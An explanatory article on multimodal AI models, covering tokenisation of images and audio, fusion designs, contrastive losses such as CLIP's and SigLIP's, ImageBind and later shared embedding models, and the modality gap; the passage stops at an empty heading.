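# Multimodal AI models: shared embeddings, instruction tuning and any-to-any generation

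## What is a multimodal model, and what does "any-to-any" mean?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that works with more than one kind of signal, or modality. Text, images, audio and video are the common modalities, but depth readings and other sensor data also count. A model that gives a written answer to a typed question about a photograph is multimodal, and so is one that turns a sentence into a video clip. An "any-to-any" model is the most general kind, which accepts any combination of the modalities it covers and can also produce any combination of them. Very few systems fully fit that description, and authors disagree about which ones come close enough to be called any-to-any.

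### Tokens, embeddings and attention

Nearly all current multimodal models use the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. For text, software first splits the input into words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries in the original English-German system). A lookup table then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training (512 per token in the 2017 model). Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network also adds a vector that encodes each token's position.

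The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer they exchange information through attention. The layer computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares one position's query with all the keys by taking dot products, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and keys of length $d_k$, this is

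$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The softmax function converts the scaled dot products into weights. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the dot products from growing so large that the network almost stops learning.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, so the vector for "bank" can pick up information from "river" a few words earlier. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. The 2017 translator used cross-attention to give the half that wrote German information from the half that had processed the English. If an image replaces the English sentence, the same operation lets a language model use information from the image while it writes.

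### How a picture or a sound becomes a sequence

Pictures do not arrive as a row of words, so something has to make them into one. The usual recipe comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches with sides of $P$ pixels, which gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches yields 196 of them, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. One learned linear map turns every patch into an embedding, the network adds position information, and from there on a standard transformer handles the patches exactly as it would handle words. Halving the patch side quadruples $N$, and the cost of self-attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so fine detail is expensive.

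This design has almost no built-in knowledge about pictures, which at first lowered its accuracy. With training sets the size of ImageNet (1.3 million images), the transformer scored a few percentage points below similarly sized convolutional networks, the older image-specific design. After pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them. This meant that multimodal models could use one kind of network for both text and images.

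Sound is first converted into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, does this. Whisper resamples audio to 16,000 measurements per second, then measures 80 frequency bands in a 25-millisecond window that moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time. A 30-second clip of 480,000 measurements becomes 3,000 columns of 80 numbers, and a small convolutional stage halves the columns to 1,500 positions, one for every 20 milliseconds. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer, from *AST* (2021), treats the spectrogram as an image and cuts it into overlapping 16 by 16 patches. By its formula, ten seconds of sound make 1,188 patches.

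Video adds a time dimension to height and width. Ten frames of the small image above make 1,960 patches, which is why video models rely heavily on compression.

### Two ways to produce an output

Autoregressive generation produces a sequence one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. In symbols, the probability of a whole sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

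A language model writes text one token at a time. Training raises the probability it gives to the token that actually came next, and a mask inside self-attention hides later positions so that the model can't look ahead. To generate images the same way, a system usually needs a finite vocabulary of image pieces. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an encoder and a decoder learn this vocabulary as a codebook, whose entries, called discrete visual tokens, stand for small regions of an image. The transformer predicts codebook entries in order, and the decoder turns them into pixels.

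Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, a fixed procedure repeatedly adds a little random noise to a real image $x_0$ until only noise remains, and the network learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ in the corrupted image $x_t$ by minimising $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2$. To make a new image, the system starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text prompt. Flow matching, a closely related method, uses a straight path between noise and data. In the notation of *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), a training example is a blend $x_t=(1-t)\epsilon+tx$ of noise and data, and the network learns the velocity $x-\epsilon$ that leads from noise to data. Generation follows the predicted velocity in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$. Unlike autoregression, both methods refine the whole image at every step.

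Zhao and colleagues found that, as of 2025, autoregressive models dominated image understanding while diffusion models produced the highest-quality images. This split causes much of the difficulty of building one network to do both.

### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest way to sort multimodal models is by their inputs and outputs. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a survey by An, Lu and colleagues (2026), uses three classes. Multi-to-text models take in several modalities but answer only in text. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, for example, takes in text, images and video. Multi-to-target models produce one chosen non-text modality, as Wan2.2 does when it makes video from a written prompt. Multi-to-multi models take in and produce several modalities. Meta's Chameleon, released in 2024, does this with text and images.

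The borders leak a little. An and colleagues file Qwen3-Omni under multi-to-target, yet their own table gives it both text and audio as outputs. And multi-to-multi is still a long way from everything-to-everything: among the fifteen models they list in that class, not one both takes in and produces all four of text, images, audio and video. (They left out products whose makers do not publish the architecture.)

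Flamingo, LLaVA and ImageBind are not any-to-any models, though they appear in most accounts of how such models came about. Flamingo and LLaVA take images and text and produce only text. ImageBind maps several modalities into one shared space but produces only embeddings, which another system has to turn into text, images or sound. Later any-to-any systems build on their ideas. NExT-GPT and AnyGPT, for example, use a language model to connect the modalities, and according to *MODUS* (2026) they train mainly on text-to-any and any-to-text tasks. The MODUS model handles text, colour images, depth maps, edge maps and several other image-like signals in a single decoder, and can go directly from one to another without using text as an intermediate step.

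Usage of "any-to-any" varies. Zhao and colleagues reserve it for models that go beyond text and images, whereas Yu et al. (2026), in *Semantic Generative Tuning for Unified Multimodal Models*, apply it to single-network models that may cover only those two. The phrase alone therefore doesn't indicate how many networks a system uses. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) distinguishes systems whose understanding and generation parts are trained jointly, systems that join separately trained parts, and "agentic" systems, in which one model calls another through an interface, such as a different company's image generator. All three can look identical from the outside. It helps to use "any-to-any" for a system's inputs and outputs, and "unified model" for a single network trained both to understand and to generate at least one modality besides text.

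### Late, mid and early fusion

Construction is also a question of where the modalities meet, and An and colleagues give a formula for each of three answers. Write $m_1,\dots,m_n$ for the inputs and $E_i$ for the encoder, the network that turns modality $i$ into embeddings. Late fusion is

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{late}}=\mathcal{G}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(\{\mathcal{P}_i(E_i(m_i))\}_{i=1}^{n})\big).$$

Separate pretrained encoders process the inputs, projectors $\mathcal{P}_i$ map the results into the token space of a language model (LLM), and an output head $\mathcal{G}$, attached afterwards, delivers the result. LLaVA belongs here. Mid fusion is

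$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{mid}}=\mathrm{Backbone}\big(\mathcal{C}(E_1(m_1),\dots,E_n(m_n))\big).$$

The encoders remain, but an operator $\mathcal{C}$, for example cross-attention, injects their features into the intermediate layers of a backbone that processes the modalities jointly. CogVLM and Qwen3-VL are examples. In early fusion,

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{early}}=\mathrm{Transformer}\Big(\bigcup_i \mathcal{T}(m_i)\Big),$$

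one operator $\mathcal{T}$ turns every modality into tokens in a single embedding space, without independent frozen encoders, and one transformer does everything else. Chameleon works this way. The roadmap reserves the word "native" for mid and early fusion.

Real models fit these formulas loosely. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, counts as mid fusion in this scheme. But it passes images through an encoder and sends the embeddings into a shared backbone, which looks much like late fusion. The difference seems to be how thoroughly the parts are trained together.

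Other surveys draw the lines elsewhere, and a reader who moves between them can easily get confused. An, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion*, and Wadekar, Chaurasia and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Multimodal Model Architectures*, measure from the language model's input, so whatever joins before the first layer is early. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) has a separate class, "native", for models with no pretrained visual encoder. The same two designs end up with these labels:

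| Source | Projected image features enter before the first layer (LLaVA) | Image features enter inside the layers (Flamingo) |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, 2026 roadmap | late | mid |
| An and colleagues, 2025 survey | early | intermediate |
| Wadekar and colleagues | early | deep |
| *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* | early | late |

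An older meaning is also still in use. *Multimodal Conversational AI* (2022) describes early fusion as combining the features of several modalities, and late fusion as combining the decisions of separate predictors. In late fusion, for example, one program might predict a speaker's mood from the voice and another from the face, and a rule would combine the two predictions.

Some researchers also use "early fusion" and "late fusion" to describe when images enter training. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, compared the two schedules under a fixed data budget, with models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. The late-fusion models trained on text alone and then switched to an image-heavy mixture, while the early-fusion models saw the same images spread over the whole run. Early fusion preserved performance on text, and late fusion reached a lower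 prediction error on image captions. But late fusion's advantage shrank with the square root of model size, so that a model four times as large keeps half of it, while its penalty on text stayed the same. The lower caption error also did not lead to better scores on vision benchmarks. Liew and colleagues therefore recommend early fusion for large models, but this is an extrapolation, since the largest models in use are hundreds of times bigger than theirs. All their runs also used a pretrained image encoder, so none of them is early fusion in the roadmap's sense. The experiments in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) support an early start more strongly, because the networks that combined modalities from the beginning learned more from images.

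### From CLIP to single networks

Multimodal models have moved from separate encoders towards one network, but not steadily. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), early unified models often used one visual representation for both understanding and generating images. Later ones tended to use two, because understanding relies on high-level meaning and generation needs fine visual detail. Some 2026 models have gone back to a single input path. The dates from 2024 onwards come from An and colleagues' roadmap, except for GPT-4o's, which comes from Zhao and colleagues.

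- **2021:** CLIP, from OpenAI, places images and their captions in one shared embedding space.
- **2022:** Flamingo, from DeepMind, feeds image features into a frozen language model through cross-attention.
- **2023:** ImageBind, from Meta, extends the shared space to sound, depth and other signals.
- **2023:** LLaVA connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model with a simple projector and trains the result to follow instructions.
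- **February 2024:** AnyGPT turns text, images and audio into discrete tokens for one language model.
- **May 2024:** Chameleon trains a single transformer on mixed text and image tokens.
- **August 2024:** Transfusion combines next-token prediction for text with diffusion for images in one transformer.
- **January 2025:** Janus-Pro gives one network separate visual encoders for understanding and for generation.
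- **March 2025:** OpenAI's GPT-4o gains image generation and draws wide attention to unified models.
- **May 2025:** BAGEL sends understanding and generation to different expert components inside one network.
- **October 2025:** Emu3.5 predicts image tokens in parallel and makes single images about 20 times faster.
- **April 2026:** TUNA-2 and SenseNova-U1 remove the pretrained image encoders and take in raw image patches.
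- **May 2026:** Lance reads and produces text, images and video with 3 billion parameters.

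## How can pictures, sound and text share one embedding space?

A shared embedding space is a vector space in which matching content from different modalities lies close together. A program can score how well a photograph and a sentence match by taking the dot product of their vectors. The usual way to build such a space is contrastive learning, which raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs. The matching pairs already exist, as captioned images on web pages or videos with soundtracks.

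### CLIP's two encoders

OpenAI's first design for CLIP was a network trained to predict each image's caption word by word, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words a caption contained. Exact wording is hard to predict because one picture can have many reasonable captions. When the researchers trained the simpler network just to match captions with images, efficiency rose another fourfold.

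The final design has an image encoder, which is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and a text encoder, which is a transformer with 63 million parameters at its base size. Each produces one vector per input, which is mapped linearly into the shared space and scaled to length one. The encoders exchange no information before their vectors are compared.

Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet as training data. They searched for 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each, so that common subjects would not dominate rare ones. Both encoders started from random weights. The largest vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors.

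### The loss, term by term

In each training step, CLIP takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. With $N$ = 32,768 this makes a table of about 1.07 billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to real pairs. For image $i$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $y_j$ the embedding of caption $j$. Both have length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1. The numerator measures the image's similarity to its own caption, and the denominator sums the same quantity over every caption in the batch, including the right one. The fraction is therefore the probability that a softmax gives to the right caption. Its negative logarithm is zero when the probability is one and grows without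 limit as the probability approaches zero. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability. CLIP also computes the loss in the other direction, from each caption to all the images, and averages the two. Researchers call this objective InfoNCE.

An image might have similarity 0.32 to its own caption and 0.20 and 0.18 to two others. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.07 and exponentiating gives 96.7, 17.4 and 13.1. The right caption's probability is 96.7/127.2, or 0.76, and the loss is 0.27. With the same embeddings and a temperature of 0.2, the exponentials are 4.95, 2.72 and 2.46, so the probability falls to 0.49 and the loss rises to 0.72.

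Large batches need a low temperature because cosine similarity cannot exceed one. Suppose an image had a similarity of 1 to its own caption and 0 to the other 32,767 in the batch. At a temperature of 0.2, the right caption would get a probability of less than half a percent because there are so many wrong ones. At 0.07, it would get 98%. CLIP learns the temperature during training, starting from 0.07, with a floor of 0.01 to keep training stable. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports a scale (one divided by the temperature) of 100 for the released models, which means they ended at that floor.

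### Classifying images without task training

CLIP can sort images into categories that nobody trained it to recognise. The user writes each category name into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the picture, and CLIP chooses the category whose sentence vector is closest to the picture's. The sentence vectors act as the weights of a classifier, so the system computes them once and reuses them for every picture. Training prepares CLIP for this because each batch is in effect a classification problem with 32,768 categories and one example of each.

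On ImageNet the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, against 11.5% for the earlier zero-shot system that Radford and colleagues compared it with. That matches the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled images. The wording of the text affects accuracy, partly because a bare class name can be ambiguous. A "boxer" could be a dog or an athlete, and ImageNet contains both the bird and the machine called "crane". Using the "photo" sentence instead of the bare name added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the vectors of 80 different sentences added another 3.5.

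The method did poorly at counting objects, judging the distance to the nearest car, classifying satellite images and spotting tumours in tissue samples. On most datasets it scored 10 to 25 points below a classifier trained with labels on CLIP's image embeddings. The image embeddings therefore contain useful information that comparing them with sentence vectors misses.

### Judging each pair separately

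The denominator of InfoNCE is expensive, because every probability depends on the whole batch, which is spread over many chips. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced it with a yes-or-no question for each cell of the table: do this image and this caption belong together? The resulting model is SigLIP, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big).$$

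The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for any other, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. The scale $t$ corresponds to $1/\tau$. The bias $b$ is added because wrong pairs vastly outnumber real ones. With the starting values $t$ = 10 and $b$ = −10, an unrelated pair of similarity 0 begins with a match probability of about 0.00005, close to the true share of matches in a large batch. Without the bias, that probability would begin at one half, and the first training steps would mostly correct a billion wrong predictions. According to *The Margin Knows the Background*, a trained SigLIP has a scale of 117.3 and a bias of −12.9, so a pair's match probability exceeds one half when its similarity is above 0.11.

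Because the sigmoid loss scores each cell independently, chips can work through the table in small blocks. On four of Google's TPU chips, Zhai and colleagues could fit a batch of 4,096 with the sigmoid loss and 2,048 with the softmax. When they trained both on the same data, the sigmoid loss did better at batch sizes below about 32,000 and peaked at about that size. The softmax needed a batch of 98,000 to reach its best result, which was no higher than the sigmoid's. Both did worse at 307,000. Researchers had generally assumed before this that bigger batches were better.

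Both losses treat every unpaired caption as wrong. That assumption is mostly correct for random web images, but in a batch of chest X-rays many patients have the same findings, so one patient's report may accurately describe another's image. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) reports that with a SigLIP-style loss and batches of 128, accuracy rose early and then fell as training went on. With batches of 1,024, it fell almost to chance, as it also did with CLIP's loss. Replacing the paired-or-not labels with estimates of image-text compatibility made training stable at both batch sizes, and the resulting model beat a supervised baseline.

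*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept the sigmoid loss and added others. A temporary decoder learns to write captions and locate the objects they mention. Late in training, the image encoder also learns to match, from a partial or masked view, the features that a slowly updated copy of itself produces from the full image. These additions improve the embeddings of individual patches, which matter for tasks such as outlining objects. With 224-pixel images and 16-pixel patches, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 68.3% for CLIP, 76.2% for SigLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2, and the largest SigLIP 2 reaches 85.0%. The loss explains only part of the rise from CLIP, because the training data also grew, reaching 10 billion images with text in 109 languages for SigLIP 2. Vision-language models often use these encoders. In the ranking from *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders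 in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), SigLIP 2 versions hold the first nine places.

### ImageBind: everything paired with images

*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) extends CLIP's recipe to six modalities by pairing each new modality only with images or video. It therefore doesn't need data for all fifteen possible pairings, many of which, such as thermal images with sound, have no large collections. It freezes the image and text encoders of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and trains four new transformers for audio, depth, thermal images and the readings of an inertial measurement unit (IMU), the motion sensor in phones and headsets. Each encoder ends in a separate linear head that produces a vector of the same length.

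The pairs came from existing collections. About two million YouTube clips supplied sound and pictures, and head-mounted cameras supplied 510,142 video clips with motion readings. The thermal set had 12,025 pairs and the depth set only about 5,000, so the researchers repeated the depth pairs 50 times. They used no labels or captions for any of the four kinds of pair. Each batch held one kind of pair, and the loss was InfoNCE in both directions, with the new modality in place of text.

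No sound ever met a text in this training, yet the two align. OpenCLIP had already placed "a dog barking" near pictures of dogs. ImageBind then pulls the sound of a bark towards video frames of dogs, and since the image encoder is frozen, all the movement happens on the audio side. Write the audio embedding as $a=v+e$, where $v$ is the embedding of the matching frame and $e$ is whatever error remains after training. Its similarity to caption $k$, with embedding $y_k$, is then

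$$a\cdot y_k=v\cdot y_k+e\cdot y_k.$$

If the frame has similarities of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.18 to three captions, the sound picks the same caption as the frame unless the error favours a wrong one by 0.12 or more. The ranking of captions carries over, but the sound and the caption need not be close in absolute terms, and usually are not. A cosine of 0.32 is an angle of 71 degrees, and images and texts tend to occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap). Girdhar and colleagues point to a similar effect in machine translation, where a system that maps several languages into one space can translate between two of them without paired examples of those two.

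They call the resulting ability "emergent zero-shot" classification. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for AudioSet, where it gives mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks the correct labels above the others.

| Input and test | Chance | ImageBind | Comparison model | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio: ESC-50, 50 everyday sounds | 2.75 | 66.9 | 68.6 (AudioCLIP) | 97.0 |
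| Audio: AudioSet, 527 classes | 0.62 | 17.6 | 28.4 (AudioCLIP) | 49.6 |
| Audio: VGGSound, 309 classes | 0.32 | 27.8 | – | 52.5 |
| Depth: NYU-v2, 10 room types | 10.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 (OpenCLIP) | 76.7 |
| Depth: SUN RGB-D, 19 scene types | 5.26 | 35.1 | 25.4 (OpenCLIP) | 64.9 |
| Thermal: LLVIP, person or not | 50.0 | 63.4 | – | – |
| Motion: Ego4D, 108 activities | 0.9 | 25.0 | – | – |

AudioCLIP, an earlier extension of CLIP to sound, trained on audio paired with text. ImageBind came within two points of it on ESC-50 without any such pairs, which is the best evidence that the indirect route works. AudioCLIP's larger lead on AudioSet is partly due to its training texts, which were AudioSet's own class names. For depth, training on real depth pairs clearly improved on OpenCLIP applied to depth maps rendered as grayscale images. The thermal result is poor for a task with only two classes.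 Specialist models trained with labels for the task remain far ahead wherever a comparison is available.

### What changed the results

Girdhar and colleagues varied one design choice at a time, using smaller models and one-fifth of the ESC-50 test, so these scores are lower than those in the table.

The image encoder affected results for every modality, even non-visual ones. Replacing a base-size image encoder with a huge one, while keeping the other encoders the same size, raised depth classification by about 7 points and audio by about 4. This fits the argument above, because a better image encoder separates right captions from wrong ones more widely and leaves more room for error. Enlarging the new encoders helped with audio, which had millions of clips, but hurt with depth, where a small encoder scored 30.7 and a base-size one 26.7.

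Audio was more sensitive to temperature than depth was. ESC-50 accuracy fell from 56.7% at a temperature of 0.05 to 45.4% at 0.2 and 24.3% at 1.0, while depth scores barely changed over the same range. A fixed temperature beat a learned one for both. In *LanguageBind*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that a learned temperature worked better in a similar system tested on depth and thermal images, so the choice probably depends on the data and setup.

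The best batch size also differed between audio and depth. Audio rose from 39.4% with 512 pairs to 56.7% with 2,048, then fell to 53.9% with 4,096. Depth was best at 512, with 47.3% on NYU-v2, and fell to 39.9% at 4,096. The depth data has only 5,000 indoor scenes, so a large batch probably contains many near-duplicates that the loss treats as mismatches, much as with the X-rays.

The largest effect came from augmentation, which means randomly altering training images so that a network does not memorise them. Cropping and colour changes gave 56.7% on ESC-50, but adding stronger distortions and erasing parts of the frame cut that to 22.6%. Girdhar and colleagues think that matching a sound to a heavily altered frame becomes too hard. The same stronger augmentation raised the depth score slightly, from 25.4 to 26.7, when the image and depth map showed the same crop of the scene. With unrelated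 crops, the depth score fell to 16.0.

### Adding a picture to a sound

Since all six modalities share one space, a user can combine two inputs by adding their vectors. ImageBind scales each embedding to length one, multiplies it by 0.5, adds the two and retrieves the stored images nearest to the sum. Given a picture of fruit and the sound of birds, it retrieves pictures of birds surrounded by fruit.

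The arithmetic behind this is simple. For a candidate image $c$, picture embedding $v$ and sound embedding $a$,

$$\big(\tfrac12 v+\tfrac12 a\big)\cdot c=\tfrac12\,(v\cdot c)+\tfrac12\,(a\cdot c),$$

so the search ranks candidates by their average similarity to the two inputs. Suppose a bowl of fruit scores 0.70 with the picture and 0.10 with the sound, an average of 0.40. A bird in a fruit tree that scores 0.55 and 0.35 averages 0.45 and comes first, although the bowl is the better match for the picture alone.

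The fruit-and-birds evidence is a set of selected examples with no score. The measured benefits vary. Adding audio to video, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, raised ImageBind's text-to-video retrieval from 36.1% to 36.8%. The gain was much bigger when Zhu and colleagues added thermal images to photographs taken in the dark. Accuracy at telling people from background rose from 62.4% to 79.3%. Adding vectors seems to help most when one input has information the other lacks.

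The same compatibility lets audio replace text in systems built on CLIP. Girdhar and colleagues replaced the text embeddings in an object detector with audio embeddings, and the detector then used a recording of barking to locate the dog in a picture. They also used audio embeddings to prompt an image generator.

### Text as the hub, and doing without one

Most practical uses compare something with text, and in ImageBind that comparison always runs through images. LanguageBind, by Zhu and colleagues, instead aligns video, audio, depth and thermal images directly with text, keeping OpenCLIP's text encoder frozen. This requires captions for every type of data, so they assembled ten million pairs, with machine-written descriptions and with depth and thermal images that other models had generated from video frames. Accuracy rose from ImageBind's 66.9% to 91.8% on ESC-50, or 94.0% when they retrained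 the audio encoder in full, and from 54.0% to 65.1% on NYU-v2 depth. On the thermal test LanguageBind reached 87.2%, but plain OpenCLIP already scored 82.2%, well above ImageBind's 63.4%.

LanguageBind's approach works less well when a task involves no text. When Zhu and colleagues tested how well models could find the sound that matches an image, LanguageBind ranked the correct sound first 10.6% of the time on one dataset, compared with 36.9% for ImageBind, which had been trained on pairs of images and sounds.

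Vyas, Chang and colleagues (2025) later confirmed the pattern in *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning*, which tested both systems and their own model, Meta's PE-AV, with the same procedure. PE-AV builds on *Perception Encoder* (2025), a contrastive encoder for images and video. It has no single hub and applies the sigmoid loss to ten kinds of pair, such as audio with video, audio with its caption, and video with a caption of the sound. Few clips come with all these captions, so a language model wrote them for roughly 100 million clips by merging the output of two weak audio captioners with a description of the video. In the table, retrieval scores are the percentage of searches that return the right item first, and PE-AV is the version whose final training used no data from the test datasets.

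| Test | ImageBind (image hub) | LanguageBind (text hub) | PE-AV (ten kinds of pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to audio, AudioCaps | 6.6 | 19.7 | 43.4 |
| Video to audio, AudioCaps | 51.3 | 9.1 | 86.1 |
| Video to audio, VGGSound | 10.8 | 1.6 | 36.5 |
| Sound classification, ESC-50 | 67.4 | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| Speech to transcript, VCTK | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50.7 |

Each hub-based model does well on the pairings it trained on and badly on those it connects only through the hub. PE-AV also had far more training data than the other two, about 124 million clips, so the table does not isolate the effect of dropping the hub. Within their own system, however, Vyas and colleagues found that adding more kinds of pairs consistently improved alignment. The speech results differ because PE-AV trained on transcripts and the others did not.

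### One network for every input

All the systems described so far give each modality its own encoder, so a mixed input, such as a photograph and a question about it, becomes two vectors. Adding them is a crude way to combine the two inputs. Multimodal language models can process the photograph and question together, so many newer embedding models are built by retraining such a model to produce a single vector.

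Google previewed its Gemini Embedding 2 model on 10 March 2026 (Choi and Duerig, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*) and made it generally available in late April (Löber, Loher and colleagues, 2026, *Building with Gemini Embedding 2*). Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, describe a single transformer, initialised from Gemini, that takes in any mixture of text, images, video and audio. The system averages the output vectors of all the tokens, and a linear map turns the average into 3,072 numbers. The loss is still InfoNCE, with two changes. First, many training examples include a hard negative, a wrong answer that resembles the right one, as an extra term in the denominator. Second, the loss leaves out any supposed mismatch in the batch that has the same query or the same right answer as the current example, which removes the most obvious cases of the false-mismatch problem.

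Shanbhogue and colleagues compared the model with commercial models from Amazon and Voyage. Recall@k is the percentage of searches with a correct result among the first k. NDCG@10 scores the first ten results and gives more credit for correct results near the top.

| Task and test | Gemini Embedding 2 | Amazon Nova | Voyage 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image, MSCOCO (Recall@1) | 62.9 | 57.2 | 58.1 |
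| Text to image, Flickr30k (Recall@1) | 89.1 | 81.6 | 89.9 |
| Text to video, Vatex (NDCG@10) | 68.8 | 60.3 | 55.2 |
| Text to video, YouCook2 (NDCG@10) | 52.5 | 34.7 | 31.4 |
| Image and question to text, EncyclopedicVQA (Recall@20) | 71.5 | – | 58.6 |
| Document pages, ViDoRe V2 (NDCG@10) | 64.9 | 60.6 | 65.5 |

They also tested whether embedding speech directly works better than transcribing it first. When spoken queries were used to search a collection of text passages, direct embedding scored 73.99 and transcription 70.40 on a measure that rewards ranking the right passage near the top. The gap widened to five points when the query and the passages were in different languages. A transcriber produces only one reading of an unclear phrase, and a mistake there spoils the search, whereas an audio embedding can keep the ambiguity.

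Their tests on specialised images show why encoders shouldn't be judged by ImageNet alone. The scores measure how often the right text for an image appeared among the top five results. The best CLIP model scored 31.6 on astronomy images and 52.2 on descriptions of artworks, while the largest SigLIP 2 scored only 13.2 and 8.4. On recipes SigLIP 2 did better, with 81.2 against CLIP's 76.5 for ingredients. Gemini Embedding 2 beat both on all of these, with 64.4 on astronomy, 67.7 on art and 90.2 on ingredients.

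Open models of the same kind appeared through 2026. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes a wave of them that cover text, images, video and audio, and builds its own on Qwen-Omni, which already processes all four. Size helps, and so does the training recipe. In *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for video embeddings, the 7-billion-parameter LCO-Embedding-Omni averaged 53.75 (NDCG@10) at finding the audio that goes with a video and a text. Its 3-billion version averaged 47.91, while e5-omni, also with 3 billion parameters, averaged 43.86. LCO-Embedding-Omni also leads the comparison in *Syn-Omni* (2026), scoring 45.5 overall on 23 video tasks against 41.4 for the 7-billion-parameter Syn-Omni.

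In *Fusion Embedding*, Tonmoy and Hoque (2026) applied ImageBind's idea of adding a modality to a frozen space. They started from a frozen embedding model that covered text, images and video but not sound, and trained a connector of only 16.4 million parameters between it and a frozen audio encoder. Although they trained only on audio paired with text, the resulting model could retrieve images by sound. Retrieval accuracy fell when they widened the connector, used an audio encoder that ranked higher on leaderboards, or rewrote the training captions with a language model. The last result seems to conflict with PE-AV, where synthetic captions outperformed real ones, but Vyas and colleagues used a language model to caption clips that had no captions, while Tonmoy and Hoque used one to reword existing captions.

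## Does closeness in a shared embedding space mean sameness of meaning?

Closeness in a shared space is relative. CLIP's loss falls when an image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, even if that caption is far away. Images and texts can therefore stay in separate regions of the space, and a caption with the right words in the wrong order can score almost as well as the correct one.

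### The modality gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP and averaged each set. The two averages were 0.82 apart, in a space where every embedding has length one, and a plot showed the photographs and captions in separate clusters. The researchers found the same separation in models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences, and named it the modality gap.

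A toy space with three coordinates shows how the ranking can still be right. The first two coordinates stand for "dog" and "cat", and the third records only whether the item is a picture or text.

| Item | Embedding | Similarity to the dog photo |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1.00 |
| Cat photo | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "a dog" | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.28 |
| "a cat" | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.36 |

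The dog photo is much closer to the correct caption than to the other one. But it is even closer to the cat photo, and the centres of the image and text embeddings are 1.2 apart.

Deleting the third coordinate and rescaling the vectors to length one would make the matched similarity 1 and the mismatched one 0. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, this would barely lower the loss, which is already practically zero because the softmax weights the right caption $e^{64}$ times as heavily as the wrong one. At a temperature of 1, the same change would lower the loss from 0.42 to 0.31. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that once every item's true partner is its nearest neighbour in the other modality, both the loss and its gradient can come arbitrarily close to zero with the gap still there.

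### Rival explanations

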